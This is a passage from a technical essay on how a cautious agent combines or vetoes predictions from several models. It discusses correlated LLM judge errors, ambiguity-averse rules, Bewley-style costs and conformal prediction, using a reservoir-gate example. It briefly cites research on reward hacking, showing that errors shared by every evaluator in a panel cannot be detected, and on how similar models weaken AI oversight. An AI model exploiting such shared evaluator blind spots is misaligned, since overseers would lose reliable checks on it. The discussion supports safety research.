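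Good models often agree because they are right, so comparing their predictions about the proposed action is not a good way to identify copies either. All nineteen favourable models predict +10, so this test would count them as copies and give them one vote between them, against one for the objector, even if they were independent. Shared mistakes or a shared origin are better evidence that models are not independent.

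### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have long dealt with models that share an origin. They tend to trust a result more if models from different research groups agree on it (RealClimate, 2018). However, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that these groups share literature, evaluation data, ways of representing physical processes and even sections of code. Models with different names may therefore have similar biases. Hargreaves and Annan also warn that agreement among climate models doesn't strictly imply that they are correct.

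Climate scientists call giving each model equal weight "model democracy", and Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, asked whether to abandon it. A common shortcut is to use one simulation from each modelling centre, but two centres may have built their models around the same core. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, report that groups often copy an existing model's code and develop it under a new name. Few climate models have public source code, so outsiders may not be able to tell that two of them are related. Later schemes weight models by how well they match observations and how much they differ from the rest, so someone must again choose a measure of distance.

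No weighting scheme can add a possibility that every model leaves out. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, borrow the phrase "a collection of best guesses" for an ensemble of roughly equally good models, and argue that such an ensemble isn't enough to cover the full range of uncertainty. A unanimity agent has the same problem if each of its models is some group's best guess about the dam, because all of them may leave out an unlikely fault.

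### How many independent checks does a panel provide?

Researchers can compare the mistakes of language models by testing them on thousands of questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from two companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

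Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that subtracts this chance agreement and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. The paper applies it to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and finds that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models.

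A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 this is k, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. However many judges there are, it never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar calculation for judges that check product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that pick the better of two answers. Their larger panel in the table has five freely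 downloadable models, each used with two styles of prompt.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

If the twenty reservoir models had the same average correlation as Kohli's judges, they would be worth about 2.4 independent models.

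Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. Unanimity was still informative, since a typical judge was right on only about 68% of all items. Some of the unanimous verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible readings, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed.

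Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that the most capable judges shared about as many errors across companies as three Gemini models shared with one another. Mixing six of these stronger judges with five weaker ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But adding weaker judges to make errors more independent doesn't guarantee better answers. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

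Reweighting the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried established methods that give better judges more weight. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues found that no single rule they tested worked best for every pattern of shared errors. When they trained a selector to choose among the rules, it picked a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets.

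### When every model misses the same thing

A unanimity agent takes a harmful action only if every model fails to detect the harm, so the most important figure is how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that average correlation can't determine this figure. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. Now suppose there are four equally likely cases. In the first, all three models are wrong, and in each of the other three, a different model is wrong alone. The errors of any two models are still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong together one time in four.

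Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. Because the count is small, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3% to 8%. Question format also made a big difference. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but all of them failed on 12.7% of the science questions Chen asked from the same test without answer choices.

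Models can also look alike in testing and then behave differently in use. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, pairs of models with different seeds in the first stage of training disagreed more than half the time about which of sixteen new answers was best.

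Groups of five reward models guided a language model better than single reward models did, and they worked best when the five used different random seeds in the first stage of training instead of sharing that stage. Taking the lowest of the five scores, as a worst-case rule would, generally worked less well than alternatives such as the average. No method removed the errors that all five shared. For example, language models trained to write factually accurate summaries made them too short, and those trained for overall quality made them too wordy.

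The reward models' own scores could not have exposed such errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a substitution. If every evaluator overrates an answer by three points, the scores are the same as if the answer were three points better and the evaluators were accurate. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They also estimate that panels of four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, but they had to measure errors against another trained evaluator, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

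## Can a model's objection be weighed instead of being final?

Economists have proposed rules between unanimity and plain averaging, in which an objection counts for more if the predicted loss is larger or if the agent trusts the model more.

### Averaging with added caution

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a widely used rule of this kind. The agent gives each model P a weight μ(P) and works out the action's expected utility under each model. It then passes each result through an increasing function φ and takes the average:

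score of a = the sum over all P of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(a)]).

If φ is a straight line, this is plain averaging. If φ is concave, so that it rises less and less steeply, a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it. The agent then dislikes disagreement among its models, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In the working-paper version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed. Her estimate is much rougher than a 20% chance in a lottery, so she may want to be more careful with it.

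A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a larger θ means more caution. With a function of this form, adding the same amount of utility to both options in every state never changes the agent's choice between them. At the reservoir, keeping the gate shut scores −1, so the agent opens it if

0.999 × exp(−10θ) + 0.001 × exp(1000θ) < 1.

This holds for θ below about 0.0036. The table shows the certain gain or loss that would score the same as opening the gate.

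| θ | Equivalent certain result |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | +8.99 |
| 0.001 | +8.26 |
| 0.003 | +3.50 |
| 0.005 | −18.8 |
| 0.01 | −313 |
| 0.1 | −931 |
| Very large | Close to −1,000 |

The rule therefore moves from plain averaging toward the worst-case rule as θ increases. Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that, as ambiguity aversion grows without limit, the agent's ranking approaches the worst-case ranking over the models with positive weight. In the limit, a model with a weight of one in a billion has the same veto as one with a weight of one half.

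### Why a bigger disaster restores the veto

The objecting model adds its weight times exp(θ × predicted loss) to the sum. With θ = 0.001, this term doubles with every extra 693 of predicted loss. The next table shows how much weight an objecting model needs to keep the gate shut if every other model assigns opening a value of +10.

| Predicted loss | Plain averaging | Smooth rule, θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
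| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0058 |
| 2,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00000045 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | About 4 × 10^−46 |

A contrived model can thus regain its veto by predicting a larger disaster, even under a prior that favours short descriptions. Adding a zero to the predicted loss takes only a few bits, which might divide the model's prior weight by about ten, but raising the loss from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies the force of the objection by about 10^39.

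Choosing a different concave φ doesn't solve the problem either. As losses grow, any such function falls at least as fast as a straight line, so a large enough disaster always outweighs the gain. The designer has to cap the loss, as with epsilon-contamination. If the cap is 1,000 and θ is 0.001, contrived models can have a combined weight of up to 0.58% without blocking the action.

In return for weakening the veto, the agent gives up the guarantee that it never takes an action that is worse than the default under the true model. It keeps a limit on the loss. Suppose the default is worth 0 under every model, and the agent approves an action that loses ℓ under the true model, which has weight w. The true model alone contributes w × exp(θℓ) to the sum, and the sum is below 1, so

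ℓ < ln(1/w) / θ.

This limit grows only slowly as w shrinks. By Ville's inequality, a true model with a prior weight of 0.05 has at least a 99% chance of never falling below 0.0005. As long as it doesn't, and θ = 0.01, no action the agent takes has an expected loss above about 760. But a tight limit requires a lot of caution. To keep the loss below 100 when the true model has a weight of 0.001, θ must be about 0.069, which is far too high for the reservoir gate to open.

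### Where the weights come from

The original axioms for the smooth rule rely on a person's preferences among bets on which model is right, and nobody may ever be able to settle those bets. Klibanoff and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but reply that bets on other events would work, provided that each event would lead the person to adopt a particular model. Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derive the rule from preferences among ordinary actions, and show that those preferences uniquely determine its parameters. They study the case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true model. The reservoir agent can't assume this while the gate is shut, because G and its contrived twin B predict the same readings.

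An agent could use its posterior weights as μ, but its decision would then depend heavily on the prior. If the objector's weight were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the gate would open for θ up to about 0.0064. If the weight were 0.01, the gate would stay shut at any θ, because even the plain average would be negative.

The axioms also require the agent to judge bets on which model is right by ordinary expected utility. That seems odd if she can't say whether the objector's weight should be 0.0001 or 0.01, since she has as much reason to be cautious about the weights as about the flood. Larry Epstein, who developed the likelihood-ratio cut with Martin Schneider, challenged the foundations of the smooth rule in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* (2010), using thought experiments in the style of Daniel Ellsberg's. In one such example, event A has a known chance of 1/3, while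 B and C share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on A than on B, but would rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C". They prefer the known odds both times, which violates the sure-thing principle.

Epstein argues that his experiments raise difficulties for the axioms and for the claim that the rule separates a person's information from her attitude to ambiguity. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that the rule handles the experiments naturally and that the experiments show some of its advantages over maxmin. The dispute matters to a designer who wants to choose θ once and let evidence change only μ. If information and attitude can't be separated, a value of θ that makes the agent sensibly cautious with one set of models may not do so with another.

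### Refusing to finish a plan

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), argue that ambiguity aversion leads to fundamental difficulties when people make decisions over time. The smooth rule has such a problem at the reservoir. Suppose θ is 0.005, so the agent won't open the gate. Someone offers it a plan to flip a fair coin, open the gate on heads and leave it shut on tails. The plan's expected utility is +5 under the nineteen models and −500 under the objector. Its score is

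−[0.999 × exp(−0.025) + 0.001 × exp(2.5)] = −0.987,

which beats −1, so the agent accepts. If the coin lands heads, the agent faces the original choice again and refuses to open the gate. It would even pay a fee of 1 for the plan, refuse to carry it out, and then pay again for another flip.

An agent that foresaw that it would refuse wouldn't pay, and one that could bind itself to the plan would open the gate on heads. But binding itself means taking an action that fails its own test at the time. A unanimity agent doesn't have this problem with the coin, because the objecting model's prediction stays negative when every gain and loss is halved.

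The example works because a smooth agent is less cautious about small stakes. Like an agent with Hill's stakes-dependent sets, it may accept a long series of small steps that it would refuse as a single plan.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

The α-maxmin rule scores an action by

α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility).

The α-maxmin rule is the same as maxmin when α = 1, and it counts only the most favourable model when α = 0. According to *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024), it has received the most attention of the theories that try to explain why people sometimes avoid ambiguity and sometimes seek it.

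At the reservoir, opening the gate scores 10 − 1010α, so the agent acts if α is below 10/1010, or about 0.0099. That threshold is the same whether opening the gate is better under nineteen models or only one, and whether the objecting model's weight is 0.5 or one in a billion. This rule reduces the worst model's influence but gives the agent no way to tell a well-supported warning from a contrived one.

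Under this rule, adding a contrived optimistic model can also make the agent act. Suppose all twenty models predict −1,000 from opening the gate, and the designer adds one with a weight of a millionth that predicts +200,000. Even with α = 0.99, opening the gate scores −990 + 2,000 = +1,010, so the agent opens it, although the posterior average is about −999.8.

If the true model is in the set and the default is worth 0, the expected loss from an approved action is less than (1 − α)/α times the best predicted gain. With α = 0.99 and a maximum gain of 10, this limit is about 0.1. At the α needed to open the reservoir gate, it is at least 1,000.

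### Setting a price on each objection

Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, keeps the model-by-model comparison of the unanimity rule but lets the agent tolerate some losses. Each model P has a cost c(P), which can be anything from 0 to infinity, and the agent can switch from the default d to an action a if

E_P[u(a)] + c(P) ≥ E_P[u(d)] for every P.

The cost is the largest loss the agent will accept according to that model. If a model's cost is 0, any loss it predicts is enough to rule out an option, while a model with an infinite cost is ignored. At least one model must have a cost of 0. Faro gives the example of a central banker with some advisers who expect a policy to bring a large gain and others who expect a loss close to zero. Bewley's rule lets the second group block the policy, but attaching a small cost to their forecasts would allow the banker to adopt it.

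In the reservoir example, suppose the nineteen favourable models each have a penalty of 0. The gate can then open if the unfavourable model's penalty is at least 1,000. Faro's rule also assigns a penalty to every mixture of models, but the mixtures don't change this result if each one's penalty is proportional to the unfavourable model's share of it.

Mixtures matter under other cost functions, for example one that sets the cost at 1/θ times the mixture's relative entropy with respect to the posterior weights. A formula of Faro's then gives the same condition for opening the gate as the smooth rule with exponential φ, apart from ties. At θ = 0.0036, the cost of the objector alone is about 1,900, which is more than the loss it predicts. The agent stops because of a mixture that gives the objector a weight of about 3.6% instead of its posterior weight of 0.1%. That mixture predicts a loss of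 about 27, roughly equal to its cost.

If the true model P is in the set, an action that passes the test loses at most c(P) under that model. This bound helps only if the designer set c(P) low for the true model. A contrived model with a finite c(P) can still block an action if it predicts a loss larger than c(P). If all utilities lie between −1,000 and +10, no loss can exceed 1,010, so a model with c(P) = 1,010 can never block an action.

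The guarantee applies to each switch separately, so losses can add up over several switches. Suppose the objector's cost is 100 and the agent can open the gate in twenty stages, each worth +0.5 under the nineteen models and −50 under the objector. If the agent treats each new position as its default, it accepts every stage, although it would have refused to open the gate all at once. A unanimity agent would refuse the first stage.

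The agent's preferences can also form a cycle. In Faro's example of four bets on a horse race, a person strictly prefers the second bet to the first, the third to the second, the fourth to the third, and the first to the fourth. Faro proves that preferences of this kind are always transitive only if every cost is either zero or infinite. He describes two ways to restore transitivity. In the first, the agent consults only the zero-cost models, so it opens the reservoir gate. In the second, every model with a finite cost has a full veto, so the gate stays shut if the objecting model's cost is finite. As with supermajority rules, the designer can instead keep the original default fixed, which also prevents the gradual drift.

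The designer may also want to combine costs from several people. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers a planner who must respect every preference that all the individuals share. Unless there is a distribution that everyone gives a cost of zero, the planner has to ignore at least one person completely, even if everyone's costs are very similar. The theorem assumes that each person cares about some difference in outcomes that matters to nobody else, so it doesn't apply to teams of engineers who share one utility function and disagree only about the dam.

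### Letting one group of models decide

The designer can also soften unanimity by sorting the models into groups, which may overlap. One of the rules in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* accepts an action if it is at least as good as the default under every model in at least one group. For example, a supermajority rule that requires an action to pass under nineteen of twenty models treats every possible set of nineteen as a group. An agent that follows this kind of rule is sure to avoid actions that are worse than the default under the true model only if that model belongs to every group. A contrived model that belongs to every group can also still block an action on its own.

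### Comparing ranges instead of models

Two other rules depend only on the range of expected utilities each option could have. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2024), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, require the new action's worst case to beat the default's best case. If both cases come from the same set of models, this test is stricter than unanimity. Bardier and colleagues instead require the action's worst case to beat the default's worst case, and its best case to beat the default's best case. This test, which they describe as agreement between a pessimistic self and an optimistic self, is weaker than unanimity.

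When the default has the same value under every model, both rules reduce to unanimity, so neither opens the reservoir gate. They differ when the default is risky, as at the gate that faces either a dry spring or a flood. Suppose this gate can open slightly or fully, with these results:

| | Dry spring | Flood | Unanimity | Twofold | Dual-self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shut | 0 | −10 | Default | Default | Default |
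| Open slightly | +1 | −9 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Open fully | −5 | +1 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

Opening slightly is better by 1 under both models, but the twofold agent refuses because −9 is worse than 0. Echenique and colleagues intend the rule for people who know what results an action could have but not how those results depend on the state of the world. They mention the ancient Romans, who added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about microorganisms. The rule can also use a different set of models for each option, for example a larger set for a new medical treatment than for the established one.

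The twofold rule gives a stronger guarantee than unanimity. An approved action is better than the default even if one model in the set is right about the action and a different one is right about the default. But the agent acts less often, and a model can block an action even when it rates that action above the default. Suppose a contrived model assigns a value of 1,000,000 to keeping the gate shut and 1,000,010 to opening it. A unanimity agent would count this as support for opening the gate. A twofold agent would keep it shut unless opening were worth more than 1,000,000 under every model.

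Under the dual-self rule, an approved action can be worse than the default under the true model, but its expected utility will at least be higher than the default's worst case. In the table, the agent opens the gate fully because the result is always better than −10, although it loses 5 if the spring is dry. The flood model allows this by lowering the default's worst case and raising the action's best case. With only the dry-spring model, the agent would keep the gate shut, so a single contrived flood model could make it accept the loss.

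## Can a set of models carry a coverage guarantee without a prior?

The relative cut protects the true model only if the designer sets α low enough for that model's prior weight, which nobody knows. Two statistical methods, conformal prediction and universal inference, build sets from data and guarantee coverage without a prior. Conformal prediction instead assumes that new cases resemble past ones, and universal inference assumes that the true model is among the candidates.

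### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction takes any forecasting model and adds a margin based on its past errors. In the split version, the designer trains the model on part of the data and holds back the rest as calibration cases. Suppose a model forecasts the reservoir's highest water level each day, and the designer has held back 99 days. Each day gets a score, which here is the distance in centimetres between the forecast and the actual level. With n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the

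⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new day contains every level whose score would be at or below the threshold. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 12 cm and tomorrow's forecast is 340 cm, the set runs from 328 to 352 cm.

The proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration days and the new day is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Ignoring ties, the new day's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. The probability of such a rank is 90/100. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α, and if there are no ties it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or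 91% here.

This holds however bad the forecasting model is. A bad model makes larger errors, which widen the set but don't reduce its coverage.

But the 90% is an average over days. If one day in ten is stormy, a set that contains the true level on every calm day and on no stormy day still has 90% coverage. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each case from a finite sample without further assumptions. A designer can ask for 90% coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as stormy days, but this is still an average within each group.

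### From sets of outcomes to sets of distributions

A unanimity agent needs a set of probability distributions rather than a set of water levels. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds one by calibrating on data in which the answer to each case is itself a distribution. Its main dataset contains sentence pairs of the kind that Kohli's nine judges labelled. For each pair, 100 people chose implication, contradiction or neither, and the shares of the three answers form the distribution. A model predicts these shares, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual shares. The credal set contains every distribution within a threshold distance of the prediction, and past errors determine that threshold.

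The experiment used 3,113 pairs, with 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the random split ten times. Average coverage met or exceeded the target for all five scores tested.

The answers of 100 people only estimate the true shares, so the basic guarantee covers the estimates. To extend it to the true shares, the designer has to assume that the estimation error changes the score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. She then calibrates at a miss rate of (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, she calibrates at about 0.082 instead of 0.1. How to choose ε and δ in practice remains an open problem.

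Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested such sets on small photographs in ten classes, treating the distribution of people's answers for each photograph as the true one. From each credal set they made a list of labels that had to contain the correct label with probability at least 0.9 under every distribution in the set. A single distribution could therefore rule out a shorter list, just as a single model can block an action under the unanimity rule.

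| Tolerated miss rate | Credal sets containing the true distribution | Average labels on the list | Lists with at least 90% true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6.55 | 97% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.72 | 93% |
| 30% | 70% | 1.18 | 84% |

Raising the coverage of the credal sets from 80% to 90% made the lists almost four times as long. A list can also be good enough when the credal set doesn't contain the true distribution, which is why the values in the last column are higher than those in the second.

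The same paper reports results for an uncalibrated credal set consisting of the predictions of several neural networks and all their mixtures. The resulting lists reached 90% true coverage on only 52% of the photographs, 61% of the sentence pairs and 33% of a set of medical images. Calibrating on cases with known distributions raised these figures to 90%, 91% and 94%. A plausible set made of whatever models are available may therefore be much too narrow, even if it contains all their mixtures.

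The reservoir agent has no data of this kind. A dam either holds or fails on a given day, and nobody observes the probability that it would fail. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only outcomes, and it also implies a credal set. Each candidate outcome has a p-value,

(1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own) / (n + 1),

and the conformal set keeps the outcomes whose p-values exceed α. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, start from a credal set that Cella and Martin had derived from these p-values. It contains every distribution that gives no event a probability above the highest p-value of any outcome in that event. At least one outcome must have a p-value of 1, which the designer can arrange by raising the highest one. They prove that the conformal set is the smallest set of outcomes to which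 all these distributions give a probability of at least 1 − α. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, extend the result to split conformal prediction. Conformal methods can also produce credal sets when the correct labels are ambiguous, as Caprio, Stutz and Li (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show.

Suppose "the dam holds" has a p-value of 1 and "disaster" has a p-value of p. The highest probability of disaster in the credal set is then p, so a unanimity agent opens the gate only if p is below 1/101. With n past openings, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the agent needs more than 100 past openings even if all of them were safe. Walley's imprecise beta model gives the same number with s = 1.

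This credal set may still leave out the true distribution. Chau and colleagues show that it contains exactly the distributions that give the conformal set a probability of at least 1 − α at every α. The true distribution for a stormy day is therefore in the set only if coverage holds on stormy days, and conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that.

### Confidence sets of whole models

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, construct a set of complete models. They split the data in two and use the first half to pick one model, P̂, by any method. They then keep every model P for which

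P(second half) ≥ α × P̂(second half).

This looks like the likelihood-ratio cut, except that it compares each model with one chosen before seeing the second half of the data. The proof uses the same cancellation as the proof for the relative cut. If P* is the true model, the ratio P̂(second half)/P*(second half) is never negative and averages at most 1, so it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The true model therefore stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α, for any amount of data.

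Splitting the data fixes the likelihood-ratio cut's failure with the fair coin, where a model overfitted to all 100 tosses excluded the true one. Universal inference picks P̂ using only the first 50 tosses, so P̂ can match the next 50 only by luck. But the overfitted model stays in the set along with the true one, because it gave the last 50 tosses a probability of 1.

Wasserman and colleagues also mention a version that uses all the data at once. It replaces P̂ with an average over the models, using any prior, and the coverage is the same whichever prior the designer picks. By Bayes' rule, this version keeps a model exactly when

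its posterior weight ≥ α × its own prior weight.

The relative cut applies the same threshold to every model, so it can drop a true model that started with little weight. Here each model's threshold is α times its own starting weight. If the objecting model in the reservoir example started at 0.05 and fell to 0.001, it has kept 2% of its weight, so α = 0.05 removes it and α = 0.01 doesn't. If it started at 0.001 and predicted the evidence as well as the others, it stays at any α. The designer no longer has to guess the true model's prior weight, because the true model gets the same protection whether that weight is small or large.

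The contrived twin B is protected too, because it keeps the same fraction of its weight as G while the gate stays shut. Any α that keeps G therefore also keeps B. The relative cut could keep at most 1/α models, but this set has no such limit, and if the model class is rich, the set will fill with twins that block every untried action.

Universal inference also gives wider sets than standard methods where those methods work. For the unknown mean of a normal distribution, a 95% universal set is typically about twice as wide as the usual interval. The method's coverage guarantee fails if the true model isn't a candidate, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) emphasizes.

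### Acting on a conformal set

Kiyani and colleagues study a cautious agent that knows only that a set of outcomes contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that, for any α below 0.5, the agent's best rule is to pick the action whose lowest utility over the set is highest. That lowest utility is a certificate, because the agent will get at least that much with probability at least 1 − α.

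They also prove that no way of choosing actions and certificates gives a higher average certificate than a worst-case rule applied to a suitably designed set. The design uses the utilities and spreads coverage unevenly, giving more to cases where it lowers the certificate only slightly and less to others. In their tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, the resulting method gave higher utility than existing conformal methods at every risk level they tried.

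The certificate doesn't limit how bad the remaining outcomes are. Suppose opening the gate has a 5% chance of disaster and α is 0.05. A set that contains only "the dam holds" has the required coverage, so the agent opens the gate with a certificate of +10. It gets +10 in 95% of cases, but opening the gate is worth −40.5 on average.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, apply conformal prediction to three language models that debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds. Each model gives a probability to every answer. The system averages the three probabilities and keeps every answer whose average is above a calibrated threshold. It acts only if a single answer remains. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, it sends the question for a full review.

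On 4,158 questions from eight professional subjects, the three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. With α = 0.05, the conformal set still contained more than one answer in 81.9% of those cases, so the system would have asked for help. It would also have asked in 31.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. Under a much simpler rule, the system asks for help whenever the top answer's average probability is below 0.95. With that rule, it would have asked in 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method has little advantage at detecting errors, but it comes with a coverage guarantee and gives the person a list of candidate answers.

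Calibration also determined how much probability one model had to give a different answer to stop the system. In law, where the models often erred, an answer stayed in the final set if its average probability across the three models was at least 0.003. One model could therefore stop the system by giving a different answer about 1%, even if the other two gave it nothing. In mathematics the threshold was 0.26, so one model alone had to give a different answer about 78%. The system acted on 6.2% of the law questions and 98.2% of the mathematics questions, but it flagged only 11.4% of the 35 mathematics questions on which the models agreed on a wrong answer.

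Those shares come from a policy that acts in the first round that leaves a single answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only a round chosen in advance, whereas this policy chooses the round based on its result.

Even in a fixed round, the error rate among the cases on which the system acts can be higher than α. Misses make up at most a fraction α of all cases, but they could all fall among the cases with a single answer. The guarantee therefore limits errors among actions only to

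α / (the share of cases in which the system acts).

Before any debate, the system would have acted on 26.8% of the engineering questions. For those questions, this limit is about 19%, but only 3.1% of the answers were wrong. In law, the system would have acted on 1.5% of the questions. The limit there is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, although all of those answers were right.

### The calibration cost of rare events

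A very small α requires a lot of data. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.005, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist. The set then has to contain every possible outcome, including disaster, and an agent that plans for the worst one keeps the gate shut. To exclude anything at all, the designer needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases, or about 2,700 years of daily records. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score on record, so one unusual day can set the margin for every forecast.

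At the reservoir, the size of the possible loss determines how small α must be. If the agent opens the gate in every case, α must be below the break-even point of 1/101. If it opens the gate in only a tenth of cases, all the misses could fall within that tenth, so α must be below 1/1010, which requires at least 1,010 calibration cases. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the agent would need about a million calibration cases.

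A million records of days with the gate shut wouldn't help, because they include no openings.

### When the agent's own actions change the data

An agent that starts acting on its forecasts can make its calibration cases out of date. If operators used to open the gate only on calm days and the agent also opens it in storms, the new openings aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) correct for this shift. They start with data from a policy known to be safe and weight each past case by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same action in that situation. Suppose the safe policy opened the gate on a random 10% of 1,000 days, which caused two overflows, and there were none on the other days. For a new policy that opens the gate on 50% of days, each past opening counts five times, so the estimated risk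 rises from 0.2% to 1% a day.

They use these estimates to limit how far the new policy can depart from the safe one, by capping the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. Their method starts from the safe policy and tries higher caps, stopping before the first one whose cautiously adjusted estimate exceeds the tolerance. Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would instead favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. With this method, the expected loss stays within the chosen tolerance if the loss has a known maximum, the environment itself doesn't change, and the method meets some technical stability conditions. In one test on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

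*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) covers controllers that engineers update in stages, and adds an offset to the old threshold. The offset bounds how far the policy change could have shifted the scores, so the old calibration data still give a guarantee for the new policy, with a wider margin when the possible shift is larger.

Wang and colleagues suggest online conformal methods for environments that change over time. A simple version adjusts the margin after every forecast. With α = 0.1, it might widen the margin by 9 cm after a miss and narrow it by 1 cm after a hit, so the margin holds steady only if about one forecast in ten misses. If errors never exceed 100 cm, the margin stays within a range 110 cm wide. Over 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is then within 1.1 percentage points of 10%, regardless of the weather or the agent's actions. But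 the method widens the margin only after a miss, which is too late if the miss has already caused a dam to break.

These corrections don't extend to an action that nobody has tried. The safe policy gives such an action zero probability, so any finite cap on the ratio forces the new policy to do the same. An offset would need a bound on what happens when the gate opens, which is what G and B disagree about. The designer could calibrate on the first openings of gates at other dams, but would then have to assume that this dam is exchangeable with them, which is false if only this spillway has a crack.

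## What is guaranteed when the true environment is outside the set?

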